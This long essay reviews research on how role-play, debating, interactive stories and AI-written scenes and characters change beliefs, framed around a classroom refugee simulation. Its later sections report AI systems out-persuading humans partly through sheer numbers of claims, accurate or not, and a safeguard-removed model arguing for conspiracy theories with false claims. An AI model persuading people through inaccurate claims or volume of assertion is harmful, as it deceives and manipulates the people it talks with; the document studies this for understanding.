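The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from debating competitions, where organisers already assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. Debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. They knew that sides were assigned at random, so they had no reason to treat the assignment as a hint about who was right.

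The researchers questioned the debaters at the start of the competition, just before each debate and just after it. For a debate on whether to regret freedom of movement in the European Union, one question was about a 2018 opinion survey. Debaters had to estimate how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without routine border checks. The answer is a matter of fact, but "yes" would help one side's case. More accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning money, so they had a reason to report what they really believed.

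The debaters on the two sides started with the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side thought the facts that suited it were more likely to be true, with a gap of 7 percentage points between them (an effect of 0.26). After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap was still 5 points. On the second day of the online competitions, about four-fifths of the post-debate gap remained, even though the debaters had argued about at least one other topic in between.

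The debaters also became more confident in their side's case. They estimated how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same topic, an outcome that did not depend on their own skill. Before the debate, the two sides' estimates differed by 6 points. Attitudes changed less. When debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one that supported a particular side, their assigned side had no clear effect on the split before the debate and only a small one after it.

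Averaged over all three measures, the effect was 0.18, much smaller than the 0.87 in the earlier laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They suspect that journals favour large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which opinions shift easily. Topic also mattered at the competitions, where the debate about using private military companies against terrorists had more than three times the average effect on factual beliefs.

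Still, a quarter of an hour on a randomly chosen side divided the debaters by 7 points, which is more than political outlook did. Before the debates, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by less than 5 points on the same factual questions. But the debaters were mostly young and fairly liberal, and politics would probably divide the general public more.

Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the gap. Hearing the opposing case didn't close it either, although debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards than before. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters, compared with 10 among the less experienced, but both groups were equally overconfident in their side. If that pattern holds outside competitions, sixteen-year-olds who have never debated might be more susceptible than these debaters.

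The results give some support to the idea of a biased search. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. Most of the change in factual beliefs must therefore have another cause.

This may not all carry over to a simulation. A debater is trying to win an argument, while the student playing the eldest child is trying to get her family across a border. The two are most alike when she has to make a case, as in the scene with the guard. A scene about what to pack gives her little to argue about, so any effect on her beliefs would have to come from emotion or absorption in the story.

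### Taking the side one opposes

Arguing for the other side can make people fairer, even though self-persuasion biased the debaters. Greenwald asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialised, then arbitrarily told each of them to prepare to write in favour of one or the other. The students judged whether ten arguments on the question were valid, but never wrote the essays.

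Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted arguments for it and rejected the rest. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from each side. A comparison group with no essay to write showed the usual bias towards their own opinions. Greenwald concluded that role-play may change minds because it gets people to consider opposing arguments impartially, which they would rarely do otherwise. The groups had only 10 to 15 students each, so some bias may have gone undetected. Greenwald also suspected that the effect occurs only with new arguments, and that people have already made up their minds about familiar ones.

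The assignment also changed the students' own opinions. At the end, those who had started out in favour of general education rated their views on a scale from 0 (general) to 20 (specialised). They averaged 10.2 if they expected to argue for specialised education and 6.9 if they expected to defend general education. Nobody had argued for either side yet, though they might have been rehearsing arguments in their heads.

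This seems to conflict with the debating results, but both could be true if being assigned a side pulls a person towards it. Someone who leaned the other way would then move closer to the middle, and someone who already agreed would move further from it. In the refugee lesson, a student who distrusts refugees might become fairer by playing the eldest child, while a student who already sympathises might become less willing to hear any argument for border controls.

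Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, tried to use this effect to reduce political hostility. They had 203 participants, mostly students, write or debate about divisive issues such as abortion law, and randomly assigned each person to argue for their own side or the opposite one. Other participants then judged who had the better argument and who was only pretending to believe it. To win, a participant had to seem both persuasive and sincere.

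The table shows how far people who argued for the opposite side had moved, in standard deviations, right after the session and two to six weeks later. A positive number means they moved towards the other side or towards moderation, or felt warmer towards people who disagree with them.

| Task | Position, right after | Position, weeks later | Warmth, right after | Warmth, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
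| Writing for the other side | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Debating for the other side | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

These changes are large, and the shifts in position lasted for weeks. But they are measured against people's own earlier answers, which can change for other reasons. People who debated for their own side also moved a little towards the other side. Gamba and colleagues therefore also compared people who had switched sides with people who hadn't. Among the writers, switching sides moved positions by an extra 0.78, immediately and weeks later. Among the debaters, the extra shift was 0.42 at first and was no longer significant by the follow-up.

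The results for warmth are weaker. The paper emphasises that debating for the other side produced a lasting increase in warmth, but people who debated for their own side didn't differ significantly from those who switched at either point, so switching sides may not have caused the increase. Comparing writing with debating is also risky, because the researchers ran all the debates before the writing sessions instead of assigning people at random, and only 52 people wrote.

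### In the classroom and the training room

Role-play is popular with trainers because it puts people in the middle of a problem. *The Effectiveness of Experiential Methods in Training and Education* lists emotional involvement and practice in dealing with other people among the supposed benefits of role-play. In mock negotiations and trials, where researchers have measured beliefs most carefully, participants also tend to come away thinking their side is right.

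Schwardmann and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. In one from 1992, 40 people bargained over an imaginary wage, and those acting for the union thought a fair wage was 15 cents higher than those acting for the managers did. In a mock trial with 160 people, those on the claimant's side put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than those on the defending side did. They also expected the judge to award about $14,500 more, although both sides were predicting the same judge's decision. Beliefs like these make people less willing to compromise, which is a real drawback if the exercise is supposed to teach them to settle disputes.

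When people learn their role also matters. In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues varied whether 94 people learned their role before or after reading the case file. Pairs who learned their roles before reading disagreed more about what was fair and what the judge would decide. A replication in 2019 found effects about half as large. Apparently, part of the bias arises while people read, because they already know which facts will help them.

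An immersive simulation usually assigns the role first, so the student plays the eldest child from the opening scene and learns everything else as that child. A teacher could reduce the bias by having the class read about asylum rules, displacement and border towns before anyone learns which part they will play.

*Responding to overt displays of prejudice* describes an exercise in which students take turns making a prejudiced remark, responding to it and looking on. The exercise adapts research from around 1950, in which roughly 80% of participants preferred any kind of objection to silence. It aims to let students explore such encounters from every position, including how to respond. However, self-persuasion could in principle also affect the student who speaks for the prejudiced side. A teacher can lower that risk by keeping the turn short, giving the speaker a fixed line instead of asking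 for arguments, and making sure that every student also gets to object.

Poverty simulations usually have a more lopsided cast. Students typically play a family trying to get through a month on too little money, while volunteers play the landlord, the employer and the welfare office. The students practise explaining why the rent is late but not why the landlord needs it. That may suit trainee nurses and social workers, who will meet many such families, but in a class discussing housing policy it favours one answer before the discussion starts. As with the disability simulations discussed earlier, an afternoon without money may teach students about panic but little about how people manage for years.

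The choice of roles in the refugee simulation is persuasive in the same way. If every student plays the eldest child, they all look for reasons to let the family in. A group that wanted fewer refugees admitted could cast everyone as an overworked border officer who has to justify each refusal. Evidence from debates suggests that playing a role shifts beliefs slightly on average, perhaps by a few percentage points on factual questions, and more on some topics or with inexperienced students.

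Giving the guard better lines probably won't balance the lesson, since an hour of strong opposing argument hardly changed the gap between the debaters. Having students swap parts halfway through looks more promising. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters at the competitions shrank during the debates, and Schwardmann and colleagues think this may be partly because many people were arguing against their own politics.

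## Do stories persuade more when the reader makes the choices?

Stories can change people's minds without presenting an argument. Films, television series and radio dramas have small effects on what people believe and do, and some of these effects last for weeks. Researchers know much less about whether stories persuade more when the audience decides what happens next. In the best-controlled experiment, readers who made the choices felt more responsible for the story but gave no more to charity afterwards.

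### Why a story might meet less resistance

People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them often argue back in their heads, which psychologists call counter-arguing. A student who reads a leaflet in favour of admitting more refugees may think of the housing shortage before she reaches the second paragraph. If she instead reads a story in which a driver has taken a refugee family's money and is two hours late, she wants to know whether he will come, and she would have to stop following the plot to argue about the housing shortage.

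Two kinds of involvement are thought to make stories more persuasive. One is narrative transportation, or absorption in the story. The other is identification, which *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) describes as losing some awareness of oneself and feeling and thinking along with a character. According to *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), an absorbed reader may not notice the attempt to persuade her. A reader who feels close to a character may trust that character and so accept a view she would normally dispute.

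The communication researchers Slater and Rouner went further and argued that transportation and counter-arguing can't happen at the same time. On their view, a reader who objects to the message can't have been fully transported. That makes the theory hard to disprove, so it is safer to look at how much stories persuade people.

### What films and radio dramas do

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments with 24,380 people. The stories ranged from *The Hunger Games* to a sitcom designed to reduce prejudice against Arabs and Muslims. All were films, television or audio, so the results describe audiences who had no say in the plot.

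In 63 of the experiments, the comparison group got no message or an unrelated one. In the other 14, it got the same content without a story, for instance as a factual film.

| Outcome | Effect compared with no message or an unrelated one | Effect compared with a plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14 |
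| Views of what other people do or approve of | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.08 |
| All outcomes together | 0.24 | 0.23 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. The 0.44 for attitudes is large but so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from −0.54 to 1.43. For beliefs, the best guess is that people learn from stories and would have learned about as much from a plain account. So the teacher could probably use a good factual text to teach her class how refugees travel, at least if the students read it.

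The main strength of stories may be that they get people to pay attention. Viewers in several of the experiments enjoyed the story more than the plain version, and people may choose to watch a drama whose message they would avoid in a leaflet. Rahmani and colleagues couldn't check this, because none of the experiments that compared the two formats let people decide whether to watch. This advantage would matter little in a classroom, where nobody can leave, but a great deal to a campaign that puts a simulation online and hopes opponents will try it.

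Almost all the studies that tested people both soon after a story and again later found that its effect had declined. Experiments that tested people straight afterwards found an average effect of 0.27, and those that waited between a week and two years found 0.20. That difference wasn't significant, but these were mostly different experiments with different stories, so the comparison is weak evidence that the effects last.

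The effect also seems to depend on the setting. It averaged 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where people usually encountered the story under more natural conditions. The field average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A lesson is like a laboratory experiment in one way, since students have to sit through it.

The changes also tend to be narrow, and few experiments have found a story that altered people's values in general. A film may make someone more willing to admit refugee families without changing the rest of their politics. Stories made to change minds worked no better than ordinary entertainment (0.23 and 0.24), so a requester's wish to persuade is a poor predictor of how persuasive the result will be.

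Oschatz and Marker looked only at studies that compared a story with a plain message and tested people twice. In these 14 studies, the story's advantage was 0.14 immediately and 0.16 later, on average after about two months. Both figures were statistically significant and are compatible with the much rougher 0.23 above. They measure the gap between the two formats, so they don't show how much of either format's effect lasted. The story's advantage didn't fade, although some researchers had expected it to because an absorbed reader thinks less about reasons. Again there was no reliable advantage for beliefs. All but two of the studies were about health topics, such as cancer screening, so the results may not apply to asylum policy.

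Their results offer little support for the idea that absorption explains most of a story's persuasive effect. In the seven studies that measured absorption, people were more absorbed in the story than in the plain message, and absorbed people were slightly more persuaded immediately afterwards. But absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the story's advantage at that point, and for no detectable part of it later. The estimate is rough because there were so few studies, but if it is close to right, most of the advantage comes from something other than absorption.

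### Letting the reader decide

Choice could plausibly make a story more persuasive. A student who decides what the eldest child does will usually choose something she agrees with, which should make it easier to identify with the child. She may also feel responsible for what follows. But stopping to pick an option could pull her out of the story.

This is hard to test because people who make different choices also read different stories. If students who play the refugee story turn out more sympathetic than students who read it, that may be because the players happened to choose a more harrowing route. A yoked design removes this problem. One student plays the story, and the software saves the version her choices produced. A second student then reads that version without making any choices. Both see the same events, so any difference between the groups should come from making the choices.

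*Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change* (Steinemann, Iten and colleagues, 2017) used this design with 634 people. The story followed a single parent of three who loses the family's home and looks for somewhere to stay. Readers in the interactive group made eight decisions, such as whether to open a letter at once or wait until evening, and whether to stay with the parent's mother or best friend. Afterwards, everyone could give any share of a one-dollar reward to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity.

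Both groups gave about 30% of the money. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the gap was roughly one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points. People who had made the choices felt more responsible for the character's decisions and for how the story ended, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. But they didn't identify more with the parent or find the story more moving or meaningful.

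The same team had reported the opposite two years earlier. People in that study donated more after playing *Darfur Is Dying*, a game about a refugee camp, or reading an interactive text of the same story, than after reading a fixed text or watching a video. Steinemann and colleagues now think that the earlier study had too few participants and may have overestimated the effect. It also had no yoked design, so the groups may have seen different events.

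Control over a character seemed to make a difference in a series of experiments by Dillman Carpentier, Rogers and Barnard (2015), reported in *Eliciting Behavior From Interactive Narratives*. In the first, 121 young adults read about a school-leaver who sets off to become an actor. Half made five choices during the story, such as between New York and Hollywood, and the other half just clicked to the next page. The plot stayed the same whatever the readers chose. During the journey, the character secretly helped a father who couldn't afford his extra luggage and gave money to a homeless musician. The readers had no control over these good deeds.

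At the end, participants could leave, or they could stay for an extra task and then click on a website so that a sponsor would donate to charity. Readers who had made choices had almost three times the odds of staying. Since half of all participants stayed, that would correspond to roughly 63% of the readers who made choices staying, compared with 37% of the other group.

The later experiments, with 409 people, used stories about an actor who fails and a student who forgot an exam. Control again made readers feel more connected to the character, by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, and readers who felt more connected were more likely to click for charity. Apart from this link through connection, control no longer had a statistically significant effect on clicking.

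The link is open to doubt. The connection score included questions about how much readers controlled the character and felt responsible for them. People who had made the choices would score higher on those questions even if they felt no closer to the character. When Steinemann and colleagues measured responsibility and identification separately, only responsibility rose. The link could also arise because helpful people bond more easily with characters.

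### Two ways to reconcile the experiments

Steinemann and colleagues suspect that the choices they gave readers were too trivial. In *Darfur Is Dying*, one wrong move can mean capture by a militia, whereas opening the letter late means the parent loses one day of packing. That may explain why their two studies had conflicting results, but it doesn't explain the result for the actor story, in which the choices had no consequences.

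Imitation is the better explanation. The actor and the student were generous, and readers who had controlled them may have imitated them. The homeless parent mostly needed help, so a reader who imitated the parent had no particular reason to donate. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues had planned their experiments around imitation, and they suggest next testing a story in which the character does nothing charitable. The two kinds of generosity also differed in difficulty, since a few minutes of clicking is easier to give than money one has just earned.

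If imitation explains the results, playing the eldest child may do little to make students help refugees, because the child spends the story fleeing. Playing a volunteer in the camp might do more. But both teams measured acts of charity and didn't test whether making choices had changed readers' beliefs or their attitudes to homelessness. They also offered only a handful of fixed options, which gave readers far less freedom than a story in which an AI system responds to whatever they type. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on the teacher's main question, whether making choices changes what students think.

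### Games in which the player spreads the lies

Some games give players a role that the designers want them to reject. In *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played, players run a social media account and try to win followers and credibility by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, including impersonating people, inventing conspiracy theories and stirring up emotions.

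The designers expect players to become less drawn to conspiracy theories, even though the debaters came to believe the side they argued for. They rely on inoculation theory, which compares misinformation to a virus. Someone who has seen a weakened form of a trick, along with a warning about it, should resist the trick better next time.

After the game, players usually rate false headlines as less reliable than before. Researchers disagree about whether players have become better at telling true from false or only more suspicious of everything. For example, a player might believe eight of ten true headlines and four of ten false ones before the game. If she believes eight true and two false ones afterwards, she has become better at telling them apart. If she believes six true and two false ones, she has only become more suspicious. A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would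 see the same improvement in both cases.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, think suspicion is the more common result. Two of them had earlier reanalysed the existing data on the game and found better discernment in only two cases. One was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may just have been easier.

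So the team ran a similar study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two headline sets for half of them. Before the game, a participant would have rated a random true headline above a random false one about 73% of the time, and afterwards about 72%. Participants didn't become more suspicious overall either. The study was too small to detect a slight improvement, and having only two true headlines in each set made the test imprecise.

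Seabrooke and colleagues also suggest why the game might fail. It spends little time on recognising true news, and some of its warning signs, such as polarising coverage, appear in reputable newspapers too.

Larger analyses haven't settled the matter. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered just eight studies.

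But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reports that inoculation made people stricter without making them more discerning. Any improvement in discernment is probably small, since the statistically significant gains that Seabrooke and colleagues list are all below 0.2, except in the Indian study.

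It isn't clear that playing the villain helps, either. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) made two versions of a game called *Bad Vaxx*. In one, players are apprentices to four characters, including a fake expert called Dr. Forge, who spread vaccine misinformation. In the other, players try to defeat these characters.

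Across three studies with 2,326 people, both versions made players better than non-players at telling manipulative posts from other posts. The effect was 0.31 for those who fought misinformation and 0.16 for those who spread it, though the two groups of players didn't differ significantly in any single study. In two of the three studies, players who had fought misinformation did better at deciding which posts to share.

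*Bad Vaxx* players who acted as the villains' apprentices rated misleading posts as more manipulative than non-players did. This is mildly reassuring for a teacher who wants a student to play a smuggler or a brutal guard. However, the game keeps warning its players about the tricks they are using, and a simulation without such warnings might have a different effect.

### Free choices under fixed rules

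Players of *Bad News* can decline to use a dirty trick, but the game then encourages them to use one and rewards them when they do. The designers decided in advance which choices would work, and in this case their decision supports the lesson that such tricks attract followers. The author of any branching story can also decide which choices succeed.

Students in the refugee simulation might be free to choose between applying for a visa and paying a smuggler. If the author has decided that every visa application fails, a class of thirty could report thirty failures, which together contain no more information than the author's one decision. But each student has tried it for herself, so comparing notes afterwards seems to confirm the result.

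Rules can also be too subtle to notice. An author might give the legal route a one-in-twenty or a one-in-three chance of success, and a student who plays once can't tell which.

Most people who played *Darfur Is Dying* in the 2015 study lost. That may be a fair way to convey danger, but players can only tell whether the game's odds are realistic by checking them against the facts about Darfur, not by playing again. *Spent*, a game about poverty, gives the player $1,000 to get through a month as a single parent who has lost a job. Whether the money lasts depends on the prices and accidents the designers chose. A player who finishes with money left may conclude that poor people only need to budget better, while one who keeps running out may conclude that budgeting is useless.

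Fixed rules aren't a fault in themselves. A flight simulator also has fixed rules for which manoeuvres end in a crash, but its designers can check them against real aircraft. The designers of a story about refugees have no such check for many of their rules, though official figures may exist for some, such as how often visa applications succeed.

Choices that change nothing can mislead people as well. In the story about homelessness, a friend always offered the family a home, but the readers who had made the choices still felt more responsible for the outcome. An author could use the same effect to make people feel guilty. If the uncle who has stopped answering his phone dies in every version of the refugee story, a student who decided not to wait for him may think that she could have saved him. When the story has a fixed set of branches, the teacher can read them all before the lesson and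 find out that he always dies.

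## What does AI add when it writes the scenes and plays the characters?

If an AI system writes each scene only after the student has typed something, the teacher has no fixed branches to read beforehand. Each student gets a different story, which the system can fit to that student's life. AI-written stories can make a distant problem feel much closer, but they change people's views less reliably. AI systems that argue a case can move opinions by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, though most of that shift disappears within months.

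### From a form to a suggested sentence

The main test of AI-written stories so far is the As-If Machine, the system people use to co-write a story about their own lives. Suppose a participant in its scenario about an attack on satellites says on the intake form that she takes the bus to work and pays for everything by phone. The Initializer, the first of the system's four language-model agents, writes an opening in which the screen at her bus stop goes blank. The Predictor forecasts that she won't be able to buy lunch, and the Storyteller turns this into a short plot.

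She sees only the opening, but the fourth agent, the Autocompleter, also has the plot when it suggests her next words. As a result, she can't tell where its suggestions are leading.

In two experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, participants accepted about one in six of the software's 23,496 suggestions. The software mostly supplied places and objects ("street", "kitchen"), while participants supplied the feelings ("worried", "panic"). A participant may find fear more convincing when she writes it herself.

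### Closer, but not always more supportive

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the second, with 894, was about the attack on satellites. In both, about a third of the participants spent six or seven minutes co-writing a story about the issue. Another third read an expert-written story about it, and the rest used the co-writing software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

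The table shows how far people who co-wrote about the issue were ahead of the other two groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Psychological closeness | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes to policy | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
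| Attitudes to policy | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness increased by almost the same amount for both issues, but attitudes changed much more on satellites. People who had written about the attack rated how important satellite security was to them personally at an average of 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 72 for those who had read the expert's story and 69 for those who had written about something else.

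The small gain on science funding is shaky. Readers of the expert's story were, if anything, slightly less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated, which accounts for part of the As-If Machine's lead. The plots also differed, with the expert's story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy and the As-If Machine's about a long wait for a specialist.

Co-writing tended to have more effect on people who knew little about the issue. On science funding, people who rated their familiarity at 1 or 2 out of 7 were 0.32 more supportive than similar people who read the expert's story. Among everyone else, the difference was zero. On satellites, the difference was 0.47 even among the more familiar group.

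Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect, but didn't directly test, that many people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. If they are right, a simulation of a refugee's journey should change few adults' minds, because most have been hearing about refugees for years. Sixteen-year-olds may have less settled views. A campaigner would gain most from this method on an issue that hardly anyone has thought about, where the audience is also least able to notice that a scenario is false or one-sided.

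Closeness seems to have mattered more than narrative transportation, which the developers had built the system around. Closeness statistically explained much of the change in attitudes, while transportation alone explained almost none. These are correlations, so they don't prove that closeness caused the change. Participants who felt more in control of the story were no more supportive than others, which fits the earlier experiments on letting readers make the choices.

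It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the AI. Unlike readers of the expert's story, participants had a story about themselves, wrote most of it, and had software to help them. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Participants who accepted many of the software's suggestions didn't differ in closeness or attitudes from those who accepted few. A useful comparison would be people writing about the same scenario without any software. If their views changed just as much, the result would mostly be another case of self-persuasion.

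### An aunt who had died

Software that writes about somebody's life has to fill in details it wasn't given. Two of the 298 participants in the satellite experiment complained about suggestions with untrue details, such as a call to an aunt who had died. That is a small number, but the teacher's class might include a student who has fled a war herself. If the software has been told that she has a brother but not that he was killed, it could suggest that she phone him.

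Specific details made the stories vivid but also gave people something to doubt. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait for a doctor was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. Some accepted that waits can be long but didn't believe that funding cuts were to blame. In the second experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed more in the second experiment than in the first. A classroom scene may therefore affect students even if they complain that it was unrealistic.

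Some participants focused so much on their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, a problem raised in 13% of the critical comments on the science story. Critics of the satellite story said it showed the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or what could prevent it. A student in the refugee lesson could likewise learn how it feels to wait for a driver without learning why her family had no legal way to leave.

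Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could be misused to make a risk, even an invented one, feel personal to a chosen audience. As safeguards, they mention that participants write the story themselves and can reject any suggestion, and that the researchers told them the general scenario beforehand. But another user of the software could leave out that notice, and would also control the scenario and how strongly the agents steer. Being able to reject suggestions may not protect people much either, if those who accept few are affected as much as those who accept many.

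### Letters from 2050

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) found that a more personal story had much less effect. They showed 1,654 American parents two versions of the year 2050, one where the world had acted on climate change and one where it hadn't. Some parents read a factual report, and others read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050. The rest gave the software their child's name, age, gender and location, then read letters from that child as an adult.

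Parents who read either kind of letter felt more empathy for people living in 2050 than parents who read the report, but they were no more supportive of a package of climate policies. Average support in the two letter groups was 0.01 and 0.05 points lower on a seven-point scale. Parents who read the letters were also not significantly more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The child's letters did no better than the stranger's on either measure.

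The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a moving story can defeat its purpose. A parent may care more about people in 2050 but have less hope that anything will help them.

Powdthavee and colleagues counted only parents who had opened both versions of the future, which left 659 in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If the letters put off a particular kind of parent, the remaining groups were no longer comparable, which could hide a real effect.

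At least two differences could explain why the satellite story changed attitudes and the letters didn't. Climate change is a familiar subject, so many parents probably already had settled views on it. And the parents only read, whereas the As-If Machine's users wrote. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these mattered.

### Playing a caregiver, or talking to a group

*A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a form closer to the refugee lesson. Each of the 100 participants spent a simulated day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described a scene and suggested a few responses. The player could pick one or type something else, and the model wrote what happened next. One or two scenes were about private life, such as a police officer forgetting a relative's birthday. At the end, the model wrote a review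 of the player's choices, with a note that the real job is more complicated.

Participants understood the jobs better afterwards and reported strong empathy with the people who do them. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that a short leaflet about caregiving would have worked as well. Some people may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Yuan and colleagues wanted the stories to show the prejudice these workers face, and they let the model invent examples. In interviews with 15 participants, some said the stories lacked detail or unintentionally reinforced stereotypes. A teacher who asks for realistic hostility towards refugees takes a similar risk, because the model may write insults that some of her students had never heard.

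An AI system can also speak for a group instead of letting someone play one of its members. In the *GroupEnvoy* study (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026), three Chinese students in Japan discussed how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory. The researchers gave the transcript to a language model, which then represented the three in text chats with Japanese students working on the same problem. Nine Japanese students chatted with this agent, and eight read the same material as a document.

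Anxiety about meeting Chinese students fell in both groups, by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who talked to the agent and by 0.34 among those who read the document. With only 17 participants, the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study can't show whether talking to the agent reduces anxiety more than reading does.

The interviews suggest that the agent may have drawbacks. Some students let it think about the Chinese students' point of view instead of trying to do so themselves. They also found it hard to see individuals behind the group the agent represented. By contrast, students who had read the document came away with more empathy for what the Chinese students had lived through.

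When GroupEnvoy goes beyond what the three students had discussed, it first labels what follows as inference. A refugee character like Amina, if built on real testimony, could do the same, so that students would know which parts of her story a real person had told. Hata and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which live online contact with real members of another group worked better than other kinds of indirect contact, while taking on a group member's body in virtual reality had no significant effect by itself. Talking online with a real refugee might therefore be more useful than talking to an AI character or taking on a refugee's body in virtual reality.

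### Characters that argue

The border guard could also try to talk the student into his own view of migration. Until recently, there was little reason to think that an AI guard would do this better than a human actor. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies published up to May 2025 and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people (*g* = 0.02).

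Newer models are now more persuasive than people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The comparison group chatted about a neutral topic.

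| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and they could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

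The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could also barely tell when they were being lied to.

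An AI playing a border guard can't recite 37 facts while searching a suitcase and still be believable. If it speaks in short lines, it is more like the slowed-down AI, which was still as persuasive as a coached champion. A voiced character would fall between the slowed-down and full-speed AI, because people can speak faster than they type but can't take in 294 words at once.

Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the AI to persuade with information, so their results provide little evidence about AI-written stories. The human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

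The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had discussed the charity with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had discussed it with the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of the change in opinions didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

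People may also resist an AI character less than a human one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote every reply. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI system can't really change its mind, so they see little point in arguing with it. That would be a problem for the scene at the border, which teaches students to make a case only if they try to make one.

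### Misleading people with true facts

The teacher could try to limit the guard with a truth constraint, which is an instruction telling the AI system to use only accurate statements, even while it is trying to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a truth constraint in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

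The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| Version | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| With a truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

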